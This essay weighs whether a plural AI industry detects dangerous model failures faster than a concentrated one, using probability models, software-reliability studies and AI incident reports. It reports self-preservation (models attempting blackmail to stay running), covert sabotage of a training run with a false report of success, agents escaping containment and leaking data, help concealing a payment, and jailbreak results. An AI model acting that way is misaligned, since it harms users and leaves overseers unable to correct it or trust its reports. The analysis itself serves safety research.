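# Does a plural AI industry detect dangerous model failures faster than a concentrated one?

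## What the question asks

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a handful of companies build them. Sometimes these models fail in ways that hurt people or easily could, such as when an agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) posts private data online or breaks into a system that nobody asked it to touch. How soon anyone notices depends on who is looking. One argument for keeping several competing developers, rather than one company or one national project, is that together they will detect dangerous failures sooner.

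The idea that a plural industry detects failures faster is appealing because four companies have four sets of testers, and none of the four has any reason to protect the others' reputations. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on merging the Western developers, lists scrutiny of competitors' systems among the good habits that competition can encourage. It adds that a merger would leave fewer people with both the expertise and the motive to expose malpractice. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, responded that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret", as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

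Delangue, though, conflated having many companies with working in the open. Several companies can each work in secret, and a single company can, at least in principle, work openly. Competition also gives a developer reasons to keep a failure quiet, because disclosing it is embarrassing, customers may leave, and a full account of what went wrong may show competitors how the company trains its models. Adding rivals therefore means more people looking for failures but also more information kept secret, and we can't tell which effect is larger by counting companies.

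### Developers, evaluators and suppliers

In a plural industry, several developers build frontier models independently and compete for customers. In a concentrated industry, one developer or very few build all the frontier models.

Today's industry is plural but small. In March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI led a leaderboard that ranks models by human votes, with scores of around 1,500 that were within 25 points of one another, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek were not far behind. A fully concentrated industry is hypothetical, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes something close to it, a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that could in time absorb the private developers, partly by getting priority access to the most advanced chips. Firms that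 stayed outside could still build smaller models, but the number of frontier projects would go "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

Two other numbers are easy to confuse with the number of developers. One is the number of outside evaluators, which are organisations other than the developer that test models or investigate incidents, such as government institutes, non-profits and contractors. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI (2026) brought in the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess how its models had behaved. A concentrated industry could have more outside evaluators than a plural one, so what they contribute does not automatically count in favour of plurality.

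The other is the number of suppliers that all the developers depend on. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip, and Stanford HAI puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing capacity at over 60 percent. Developers can also share a source of training data. Mercor, which confirmed a data breach in the spring of 2026, has Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as customers (Nolan 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

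An industry with many developers and few suppliers is vulnerable to shared failures, which occur at several developers because of a common method, supplier or kind of training. Shared failures can also occur without a common supplier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises the possibility that models from separate developers come to process information in similar ways, and so have the same weaknesses.

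Some organisations count both as outside evaluators for individual developers and as suppliers shared across the industry. Irregular, a security company, tests unreleased models for several leading developers, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*. In 2026, a mistake in setting up its test environments let models from both Anthropic and OpenAI reach the public internet.

### What counts as a dangerous model failure

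A dangerous model failure is model behaviour, or a breakdown in a model's safeguards or containment, that causes or could have caused serious harm.

Harmful behaviour is the plainest case. OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*.

Limits on who may use a model are also safeguards, and they can fail while the model itself behaves normally. In April 2026, a small group of unauthorised users reportedly used an outside vendor to get into Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because it feared the model could be misused for hacking. VPNCentral's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment* repeats Bloomberg's report, and Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating.

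Containment fails when a model under test gets out of the environment meant to hold it. In 2026, Claude models did this during security tests that should have run offline, entering the real systems of three organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

The words "or could have done so" include near misses, events that caused no serious harm but easily could have. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that official definitions differ on whether these count. The OECD and the European Union's AI Act require an incident to have caused harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public register, also accepts near harms. Most categories in SB 53, California's law on frontier models, require harm, but one covers a model that, outside a test meant to provoke this, deceives its developer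 to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The broad definition works better for a question about speed, because a narrow one leaves out failures that the industry catches before anyone gets hurt.

Failures are also hard to count. Sidhu and colleagues treat it as unsettled whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many. By Mills's account, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were working through tens of thousands of episodes in September 2026, including escapes from closed test environments and attempts to bypass monitoring. Most had caused no known harm, and some came from tests in which staff were trying to make the models misbehave. Many of the episodes presumably repeat a much smaller number of types of failure. The measure of detection speed should therefore be how soon somebody recognises each type.

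### From occurrence to repair

A dangerous failure occurs, someone discovers it and tells others, the others check their own models, and each developer repairs what it finds. An industry can lose time at any of these stages.

Software security has used a similar sequence for years. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, lists the phases as discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment of the fix. In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to the vendor, and publication follows a fix or a deadline. In the simplest case, an outside researcher finds the flaw and the vendor has to fix it, so the researcher can publish if the vendor delays. But when an AI developer finds a failure in its own private tests, it is finder, reporter and vendor at once, and nobody outside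 knows there is anything to report.

Someone other than the developer may discover a failure. Signs of trouble may appear at a cloud provider, a partner company or a firm that has built a product on the model, and Sidhu and colleagues argue that no single actor sees all the signs.

Checking by others should be a separate stage because AI failures may transfer from one model or system to another, as *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out. Fixing the model where a failure was first found may leave the same failure in others.

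Anthropic's three containment failures show how far apart the stages can be. The earliest dated from April 2026 and went unnoticed for roughly three months. Anthropic identified all three on 24 July and went public within a week, on 30 July, encouraging other developers to run similar reviews. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and had reached two of the three by the time it published.

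### First discovery, full discovery and disclosure delay

"Faster" can mean more than one thing. First discovery is the moment anyone recognises that a type of failure has occurred at any developer. Full discovery is the moment every affected developer knows it has that type of failure. Disclosure delay is the time between a developer learning of a failure and others hearing about it.

An industry can be fast on one measure of detection and slow on another. Suppose four developers use the same flawed training method, and all four models pick up the same dangerous habit on the same day. Testers at developer A notice it after two weeks, but A tells no one. The other three developers find it on their own after two, five and nine months. The first discovery took two weeks, but it took nine months for all four developers to find the habit.

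Suppose a single developer builds all the frontier models, uses the same method, and needs two months to notice. It has no other developers to tell, so first and full discovery happen on the same day if news travels inside the company. The plural industry reached first discovery about six weeks sooner than this developer, but full discovery seven months later.

But if A had told the others immediately, and each had needed a month to check its own model, full discovery would have come after about six weeks. The plural industry would then have been faster on both measures. The two versions differ only in how long A waited to tell the others.

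The distinction disappears when a failure affects only one developer's model, since only that developer has anything to discover. When models from several developers share a failure, full discovery is usually the measure that matters, because a model remains as dangerous as before if its developer hasn't learned of the failure. A single developer can also delay disclosure to customers, governments and outside researchers, all of whom may need to know.

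The length of the delay depends partly on the incident-sharing regime, which is the set of voluntary or legal rules on who must be told of a failure, when, and how they may use the report. The regime may include a safe harbour, which protects those who report in good faith from some legal penalties.

### A fair comparison

The fair comparison is between several developers and a single developer with the same total staff and computing power. If four companies employ 250 testers each, they should be compared with one company that employs 1,000. Comparing today's four leading companies with any one of them would prove little, because the four together have far more people and computers. The single company in the fair comparison can build each basic test once instead of four times, and it can put several hundred people on one hard problem. It may also keep some rivalry, since Forethought notes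 that teams within a single project may still race one another. Both industries should also face the same laws and have access to the same outside evaluators. Otherwise, the effects of different oversight could be mistaken for effects of plurality.

A plural industry and a concentrated one may develop models at different speeds even with equal resources. Forethought expects pooled computing power to speed up a merged project, but bureaucracy and weaker innovation to slow it down, and finds the net effect unclear. Pace matters because a developer that releases models faster has less time to find each one's flaws.

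The comparison also shouldn't fix the share of resources that goes into looking for failures, because competition may change that share. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

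If that is right, a plural industry may have more failures to find. But economic models disagree on this. In an earlier model by one of the same economists, Polborn (2025), the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and each additional competitor makes all of them less reckless. Both are mathematical models of a race, and neither result is based on a count of actual failures.

A plural industry may also produce more kinds of failure, which complicates the comparison. Suppose a concentrated industry produces ten types of dangerous failure in a year and finds eight of them within a month, while a plural one produces twenty and finds seventeen. The plural industry has found more than twice as many, and a larger share (85 percent against 80), but it also has three types still undetected after a month, against two. The number of failures found is therefore weak evidence of good detection,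 and an industry that detects failures faster may still be more dangerous.

### The five premises

The case for plurality rests on five claims about how developers, and the people who use their models, behave:

1. More developers search in more different ways, and so come upon failures that a single developer's methods would miss.
2. Rivals test each other's models (cross-firm testing) and find failures that the models' own developers overlooked.
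3. Many products on the market allow comparison, so that dangerous behaviour in one of them stands out against the rest.
4. One developer's disclosure of a failure sets the others searching for it in their own models.
5. Developers disclose the failures they find.

Diverse searching, cross-firm testing and comparison between products mainly affect how soon first discovery happens. Full discovery of a shared failure depends much more on what happens afterwards. The premises about that stage depend on one another, because a disclosure can prompt others to search only if someone makes it. An industry whose developers searched widely but didn't disclose what they found would tend to reach first discovery early and full discovery late.

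## Whether more developers search in more different ways

A fair comparison gives both industries the same number of testers, so the plural industry can find a failure sooner only if its testers search in more varied ways than the single developer's.

A simple model shows how much that variety could be worth. Its numbers are an illustration and don't come from any measurement.

### If every developer searches the same way

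Suppose four developers have models with the same dangerous failure, and each finds it in its own model at a rate of 0.1 a month. The rate, written λ, stays constant, so a developer that has searched for a year without success is no closer to finding the failure than one that started today. A developer working alone takes an average of 1/λ = 10 months to find it.

When n developers search independently, their rates add up. The average time to first discovery is 1/(nλ), or 2.5 months for four developers.

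If the developers keep their findings to themselves, it takes much longer for all four to find the failure. After the first developer finds it, three are still looking, and it takes another 3.3 months on average for one of them to succeed. The third developer takes another 5 months, and the last takes 10 more. The total is 1/λ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4), or about 20.8 months.

If all four teams work for one developer, one of them still finds the failure after 2.5 months on average. Because there are no other developers to tell, this first discovery is also full discovery. After six months, the single developer has a 91 percent chance of having found the failure, compared with a 4 percent chance that all four separate developers have found it.

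If all teams search in the same way, the plural industry detects a failure no faster than the concentrated one. It matches that speed only if the developer that finds the failure tells the others at once and they can confirm it immediately. It is slower when a failure affects only one model, because that model's developer has one team looking and needs 10 months on average, while the concentrated industry has all four teams working on its only model.

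### What a second method adds

Suppose there are two ways of searching. Method A might be automated testing with millions of prompts, and method B might be a few experts who spend weeks trying to make the model misbehave. A team using A finds half of all failures at a rate of 0.2 a month and the other half at 0.02. For a team using B, the rates are reversed.

Two A teams take an average of 2.5 months to find a failure that suits their method and 25 months to find one that doesn't, for an overall average of 13.75 months. One A team and one B team have a combined rate of 0.22 per month for every failure, so they take about 4.5 months on average. The gain comes from failures that method A handles badly.

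The table gives the average times, in months, for a failure present in every developer's model.

| Arrangement | First discovery | Full discovery without sharing |
|---|---|---|
| One developer, two A teams | 13.75 | 13.75 |
| One developer, one A team and one B team | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Two developers, both using A | 13.75 | 41.25 |
| Two developers, one using A and the other B | 4.5 | 50.5 |

When two developers use different methods, the first to find a failure does so three times as fast as when both use the same method. But it takes longer for both to find it, because one of them always has the wrong method for that failure and needs 50 months to find it on its own. A varied industry therefore depends on disclosure even more than a uniform one does.

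The 4.5-month figure also depends on both teams being able to examine an affected model. If a failure exists only in the model of a developer that uses A, a rival that uses B cannot help find it unless the rival can test that model. Without that help, the developer needs 27.5 months on average, because half of its failures take 5 months to find and half take 50.

A single developer that uses both methods does as well as two separate ones on first discovery, and better on full discovery. The argument for plurality is that a single developer might choose the wrong method for all its teams, whereas separate developers would each have to make that mistake. If four developers each chose a method by coin toss, first discovery of a shared failure would take 3.1 months on average, compared with 6.9 if all four teams used the same method and 2.3 if a single developer split its teams evenly. Four independent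 choices would therefore provide most of the benefit of an even split without any planning. But AI developers hire from the same small pool of people and read the same papers, so their choices are probably less independent than coin tosses.

### Whether working apart is enough

Software engineers tested a similar assumption in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the output that most of them produce. This makes a system much more reliable if teams working separately make different mistakes.

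Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether an anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each version so that a single set wouldn't filter out mistakes the versions shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

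Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 of the million cases, compared with about 126 expected if programs with the same failure rates had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact mathematics but goes wrong with a computer's limited precision. Shared faults appeared at both universities, and the student with the most experience of this kind of programming made several of them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to make the same mistakes. They also suggested that ordinary testing catches the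 unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

Having developers work separately still helped. In about 92 percent of the cases where any program failed, only one did, although one weak program, which accounts for half of all the failures, inflates that figure. The experiment also covered just one small task, and most of the students had less than a year's work experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The central finding has lasted, however. In *Modelling software design diversity*, a 2001 review of the field, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini concluded that separately written versions do improve reliability, that experts disagree about how much, and that nobody can assume the versions fail independently.

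Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A theoretical basis for the analysis of redundant software*, had already explained how separate work can lead to joint failure. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a particular input. For two versions written independently, the probability that both fail on that input is θ². Averaged over all inputs, this is:

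average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If the versions failed independently overall, the probability that both fail would be just the squared average. The variance is zero only when every input is equally hard, so in practice two versions fail together more often than independence predicts. One version's failure suggests that the input was hard, which makes it more likely that the other failed too.

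*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the model to teams that use different methods. Each method has its own θ, and the covariance between the two θs replaces the variance. The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, in which case the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

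These models describe how mistakes are made, but *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) showed that the same mathematics applies to finding them. Here θ is the probability that a search misses a particular fault. In the illustration with methods A and B, a team that searches for five months misses 36.8 percent of the failures that suit its method and 90.5 percent of the others, or 63.6 percent on average. If two teams missed failures independently, both would miss 40.5 percent of them. Two A teams both miss 47.7 percent because they overlook the same ones, while an A team and a B team both miss only 33.3 percent.

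Littlewood and colleagues doubted that separately written programs would often do better than if they failed independently, but they thought that different search methods plausibly could, since engineers can choose methods that target different kinds of fault. This supports varied searching, but it doesn't establish that separate companies are the way to get it. The largest gains come from deliberately pairing methods with opposite strengths, which a single developer can do by giving its teams different instructions. Rivals that don't know how the others test can end up with such a pairing only by luck, and Knight and Leveson warned against relying on chance to produce diversity.

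### How often separate searchers find the same flaw

When two parties look for flaws in the same software, they sometimes report the same one. Security researchers call this rediscovery and have measured how often it happens. If it were very common, an extra searcher would add little, because someone else would soon have found the same flaws.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) collected 2,679 records of flaws, nearly all of them serious, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two parties had reported it, which was true of 340 flaws, or 12.7 percent. The rate was 10.8 percent for Chrome, 14.0 percent for Firefox, 21.9 percent for Android and 3.5 percent for OpenSSL, which had only 57 records.

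The true overlap is probably higher. People have little reason to report a flaw once the vendor has published a fix, so the records mostly cover the period before the fix, and some vendors don't record duplicates at all. OpenSSL's records list only one finder for Heartbleed, though two groups found the flaw within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years. Herr and colleagues note that many rediscoveries come from people using similar or identical tools. Two organisations may therefore count as separate searchers even though they search in much the same way.

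The figure is lower for a private collection of flaws. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) that one group of specialists gathered between 2002 and 2016. The vendors didn't know about the flaws when the group found them. In a typical year, other people discovered and disclosed 5.76 percent of the flaws that were still secret at the start of the year. They disclosed 0.87 percent in a typical 90-day period and about 40 percent over the full 14 years. Ablon and Bogart estimated that a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. A constant chance of discovery, which the illustration above also assumes, fitted their data reasonably well.

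*Taking Stock* counts duplicate reports of flaws that somebody has already disclosed to the vendor, whereas the private group kept its flaws secret. Specialists who collect flaws for attacks may well find deeper ones than the people who report to Google or Mozilla. In both studies, though, most flaws have only one known finder.

Low overlap favours having more searchers, since a newcomer's finds are mostly new. But it slows full discovery when nobody discloses. If an AI developer keeps a shared failure secret, its rivals may not find it soon, and if AI failures behaved like the flaws in the private collection, they would take years. AI failures may behave differently, because outside researchers can all examine the same copy of Chrome, whereas an AI developer mostly examines its own model. It can rediscover a rival's failure there only if both models have it.

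The reason for low overlap is also uncertain. In *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a joint presentation of the two studies, Ablon suggested that flaws may be so plentiful that searchers rarely pick the same one, or so hard to find that a second discovery is unlikely. Each new searcher will find some flaws if they are plentiful, but many will find none if they are hard to find. The rediscovery rate is low in both cases, so it can't be used to determine which explanation is right.

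Bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay to outsiders who report flaws, provide more direct evidence of what happens when more people search. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) examined 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many organisations. The number of flaws found grew in proportion to the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10. On that curve, researchers find about 2.14 times as many flaws in a programme with twice as many researchers, with no sign of diminishing returns.

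Individual researchers, however, soon ran out of flaws they could find. The chance that a researcher would find another flaw in the same programme fell much faster than the rewards rose, and many moved on to newer programmes. Maillart and colleagues conclude that each person's particular skills and way of thinking let them find some flaws but few beyond those. They advise companies to keep recruiting new researchers instead of holding on to those who have done well.

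This is some of the best evidence that different searchers find different things, but it only partly supports the case for a plural industry. The study doesn't hold total effort constant, so some of the extra flaws come from extra hours of work. Popular programmes, or those with more flaws to find, may also attract more researchers. The variety in these data is between people, so a single AI developer could have it too, by running a large bounty programme and rotating its testers.

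More developers can spread outside testers more thinly. Maillart and colleagues found that each new bug bounty programme launched in a month was associated with roughly one fewer report at each existing programme. If independent AI testers are similarly scarce, four developers will compete for people who could otherwise all test one developer's models.

### How alike the models are

Whether several developers face the same failures depends on how similar their models are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures this similarity by how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Overall agreement is less informative, since two good models will agree on many questions simply because both are right.

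On a public leaderboard of multiple-choice results covering 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time when both were wrong. Random choice among the wrong answers would have produced 33 percent. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13 percent expected from random choice. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the differences between their ratings and human ratings were also strongly correlated across models.

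Models from different companies agreed on errors only slightly less often than models from the same company. After accounting for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that a shared developer raised the rate of agreement by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) used a different measure that adjusts for accuracy and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

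Sometimes every model in a study gets the same question wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 test questions and found 160 questions that all of them got wrong. If the models had been guessing, about 23 percent of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer to such a question. The actual share varied widely, and on some questions all 37 chose the same wrong answer.

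Part of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will all give the right answer and all be marked wrong. As models improve, these cases make up a larger share of their remaining "errors", which could explain some of the link between accuracy and similarity. The résumé results can't be explained in the same way because they had no answer key, although the human ratings used as the standard were subjective.

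The larger limitation is that the studies use multiple-choice exam questions, which don't measure dangerous behaviour. A model's tendency to deceive its developer or break out of a test environment may depend on how the company trained it to act as an agent. The studies make it plausible that many dangerous failures are shared across models, but they don't show what proportion are.

### How alike the testing is

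This premise depends most on how much the leading developers' searches for dangerous failures differ. That is unknown, because nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison. Some signs point to overlap, such as the developers' shared use of Irregular as a tester. But each developer also has private tools, its own staff and its own view of which dangers matter most, which could make their searches differ in ways outsiders can't see.

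AI may be making the searches more alike. Testing a model can produce far more output than people can read, and developers can have another model grade it. Kim and colleagues studied models used as judges in this way. A judge marks a mistake as correct if it would have made the same mistake. In their data, judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company.

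This gives a plural industry a real but limited advantage. A developer with rivals can use a rival's model as a second judge, while a sole developer has only its own models. But the second judge isn't independent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites *Nine judges, two effective votes*, recent work on panels of AI judges. A standard formula shows how nine judges can be worth only two. If the errors of every pair among n judges have correlation ρ, averaging the judges' scores reduces random error only as much as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges would. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, that is about two.

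Cheap AI-written code has renewed interest in N-version programming, which involves writing many versions of the same program. This used to cost many times as much as writing one version, but *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are now experimenting with large numbers of versions written by language models. Developers could use models to produce many different safety tests just as cheaply. But if similar models write all the tests, many of the tests may be alike.

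### Similar models and similar blind spots

Similarity between developers slows detection in one way and speeds it up in another. It speeds detection up because similar models are more likely to share a failure, which makes one developer's finding more useful to the rest. In the earlier illustration, a developer with the wrong method for a failure needs 50 months to find it alone. If a rival says what to look for, the same developer might confirm it in a few weeks, because checking for a known failure is usually much easier than discovering an unknown one. If the models had little in common, the rival's warning would often lead to a search that found nothing.

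Similar testing slows detection because developers miss the same failures. A plural industry would detect failures fastest if its models were alike, its testing methods were different and its developers shared what they found. This combination may be hard to get because common training data and widely copied techniques make models alike, and when developers use those models to help with testing, their testing can become alike too.

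Disclosure can't make up for developers searching in the same way. If both developers in the illustration use method A, half of their shared failures take 25 months on average to come to light, even if each shares everything it learns with the other that same day, because until then neither has found them.

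## Whether rivals find failures in each other's models

Testing by rivals could help most when a developer's own methods are badly suited to a failure, and even a small amount could make a large difference. In the earlier illustration, a developer that uses only method A takes 27.5 months on average to find a failure that exists only in its own model. If a rival's team spends a tenth of its time testing that model with method B, the average falls to about 15 months. Almost all of the gain comes from failures that suit method B, which take 25 months to find instead of 50.

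### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2025

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models, and they published the results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. Newer models have replaced all six, so the results now matter mainly as evidence about cross-firm testing.

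OpenAI reached the Claude models through Anthropic's public API, which lets customers' software send requests to a model. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. The results may therefore overstate the danger to ordinary users, who would have had those safeguards in place.

A summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describes three kinds of test. Agents based on Claude generated thousands of simulated conversations with the models. Researchers built fictional scenarios by hand in which a model could do something harmful, such as blackmail. An investigator agent ran 50 open-ended investigations of each model, each lasting about 100 turns.

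GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with drug synthesis, bioweapons and terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. Every model from both companies would attempt blackmail to keep itself running if the scenario offered a clear opportunity and a strong incentive. Every model was also somewhat sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. The worst cases, in which a model endorsed a simulated user's delusions, occurred most often with Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1.

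OpenAI's tests included jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Its researchers disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in roughly 20 ways. The Claude models resisted most of the disguises but were vulnerable to questions phrased in the past tense, as if the user were asking about history. When OpenAI tested factual knowledge without web access, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions.

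OpenAI also put the models through 13 scenarios that tempted them to cheat or lie, running each scenario 100 times. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 did best overall. Claude Opus 4 did worse with step-by-step reasoning on than off, and its reasoning was harder to interpret. When o3 planned to lie, its reasoning usually stated the plan explicitly. Opus 4 tended to avoid words associated with deception even while deceiving, which is useful to know for anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning.

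OpenAI didn't name any dangerous failure in its models that it had first learned of from Anthropic. It wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found "generally align with our own active research priorities", and that its own tests had already shown that reasoning models were more robust. It credited Anthropic with testing some unfamiliar scenarios, including ones about whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", but valued them as further confirmation that its models behaved well.

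A developer has an obvious motive to say it already knew about weaknesses that a rival reports. But if OpenAI's account is right, the exchange did little to speed up the first discovery of these weaknesses. It did more to speed up their disclosure, because outsiders learned about them from a rival while OpenAI was already working on them.

The exchange also gave outsiders a rare look at how similar the two companies' testing is. OpenAI described many of Anthropic's tests as closely aligned with its own research agenda, which suggests considerable overlap. The models' weaknesses overlapped only partly. In one test, OpenAI told each model to act as a maths tutor that never gives away the answer, then tried to talk it out of the rule. Appeals to authority worked on o3 but not on Claude Sonnet 4, while claims that the rules had changed worked on Sonnet 4 but not on o3. In the hardest prompt,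 OpenAI calmly posed as a fellow tutor evaluating the model's teaching, which fooled every model but one.

### The limits of testing by agreement

The exchange covered only released models. Many dangerous failures happen before release, when rivals can't observe them. For example, Anthropic's three containment failures of 2026 took place during its own security tests, so no competitor with an API account could have noticed them.

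Testers from another company also know the model less well. OpenAI warned that differences in access and familiarity made exact comparisons unfair. Most of Anthropic's tests gave the models text in a way that didn't follow OpenAI's recommended practice, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Some of Anthropic's tests required the tester to write the opening words of a model's answer, which OpenAI's API doesn't allow outsiders to do. Both companies used existing tests with few changes, and the roughly two-month period left little time to adapt them.

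Above all, each company needed the other's consent to test its models. A developer can refuse to relax its safeguards for a rival or close the rival's account. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude after the tests over its terms of use, and that both companies called this unrelated to the exercise.

The two companies don't appear to have published a second exchange. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026 that they had come close to arranging one that year. A Chinese summary of the story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the proposed terms. Under a legally binding agreement, each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the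 other's data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the plan collapsed after reaching the contracts stage.

AI developers may still come to cooperate more widely. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that in mid-September 2026 OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on steps to address safety problems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on AI companies to coordinate their testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The three companies hoped to launch a standards body by early 2027, but it could set rules for testing without any developer examining a competitor's model.

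### Testing everyone's models without an agreement

A developer doesn't need a contract to test models that its rivals sell to the public. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The team, which includes Anthropic researchers, thought of jobs in which a misbehaving agent could do real harm and wrote simulations of them. They then ran the simulations with Petri, an open-source tool in which an AI auditor tests another model over a long conversation, and read the transcripts.

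In one simulation, the model plays a research agent at an AI company. Its team is about to train away another model's capacity for introspection. The agent has objected on welfare grounds, and the project lead has overruled it and restricted where it can post. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played this role, it replaced a file that the training run needed with one full of zeros. The run finished normally but did not remove the capacity. Gemini reported success. It admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked pointed questions.

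Lynch and colleagues ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the work in 19 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised action once. The other ten models hid none in their 200 runs, but many interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of its 20 runs, DeepSeek V4 in eight and GPT-5.5 in seven.

In a separate scenario, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was working on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his company, and it helped him hide a $35,000 payment to himself. It sent investors a figure that the company's lawyer hadn't approved, explained away the shortfall when one of them asked about it, and deleted the payment from a spreadsheet. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting.

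These are serious findings about rivals' models. The Gemini result is what supporters of cross-firm testing would hope for, since the covert behaviour was almost absent elsewhere. But it isn't clear that Anthropic's team found it first, because Google may have seen similar behaviour in its own tests.

The samples are also too small to rank the models. By the method Lynch and colleagues used for their error bars, covert sabotage in 11 of 20 runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 34 to 74 percent, and a model with none in 20 could still covertly sabotage its work in up to 16 percent of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro also remarked in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test, more than any other model, and this may have affected its behavior.

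The same research programme had found in 2025 that models from across the industry would turn to blackmail, corporate espionage and other harmful acts in some simulated situations. Running the same scenario on everyone's models helps with full discovery, because one team can establish in a single study that a failure is shared, instead of each developer having to find it separately. But this works only for models the team can use. The 2026 study included Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview, but no comparable unreleased model from a competitor.

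### How Google reports flaws in its rivals' software

Software companies have been finding flaws in each other's products for much longer than AI companies have. The closest precedent for cross-firm testing is Project Zero, a Google team that searches for security flaws in other companies' software as well as Google's own. It follows a strict form of coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

Google Project Zero (2019) and Willis (2025) set out the process:

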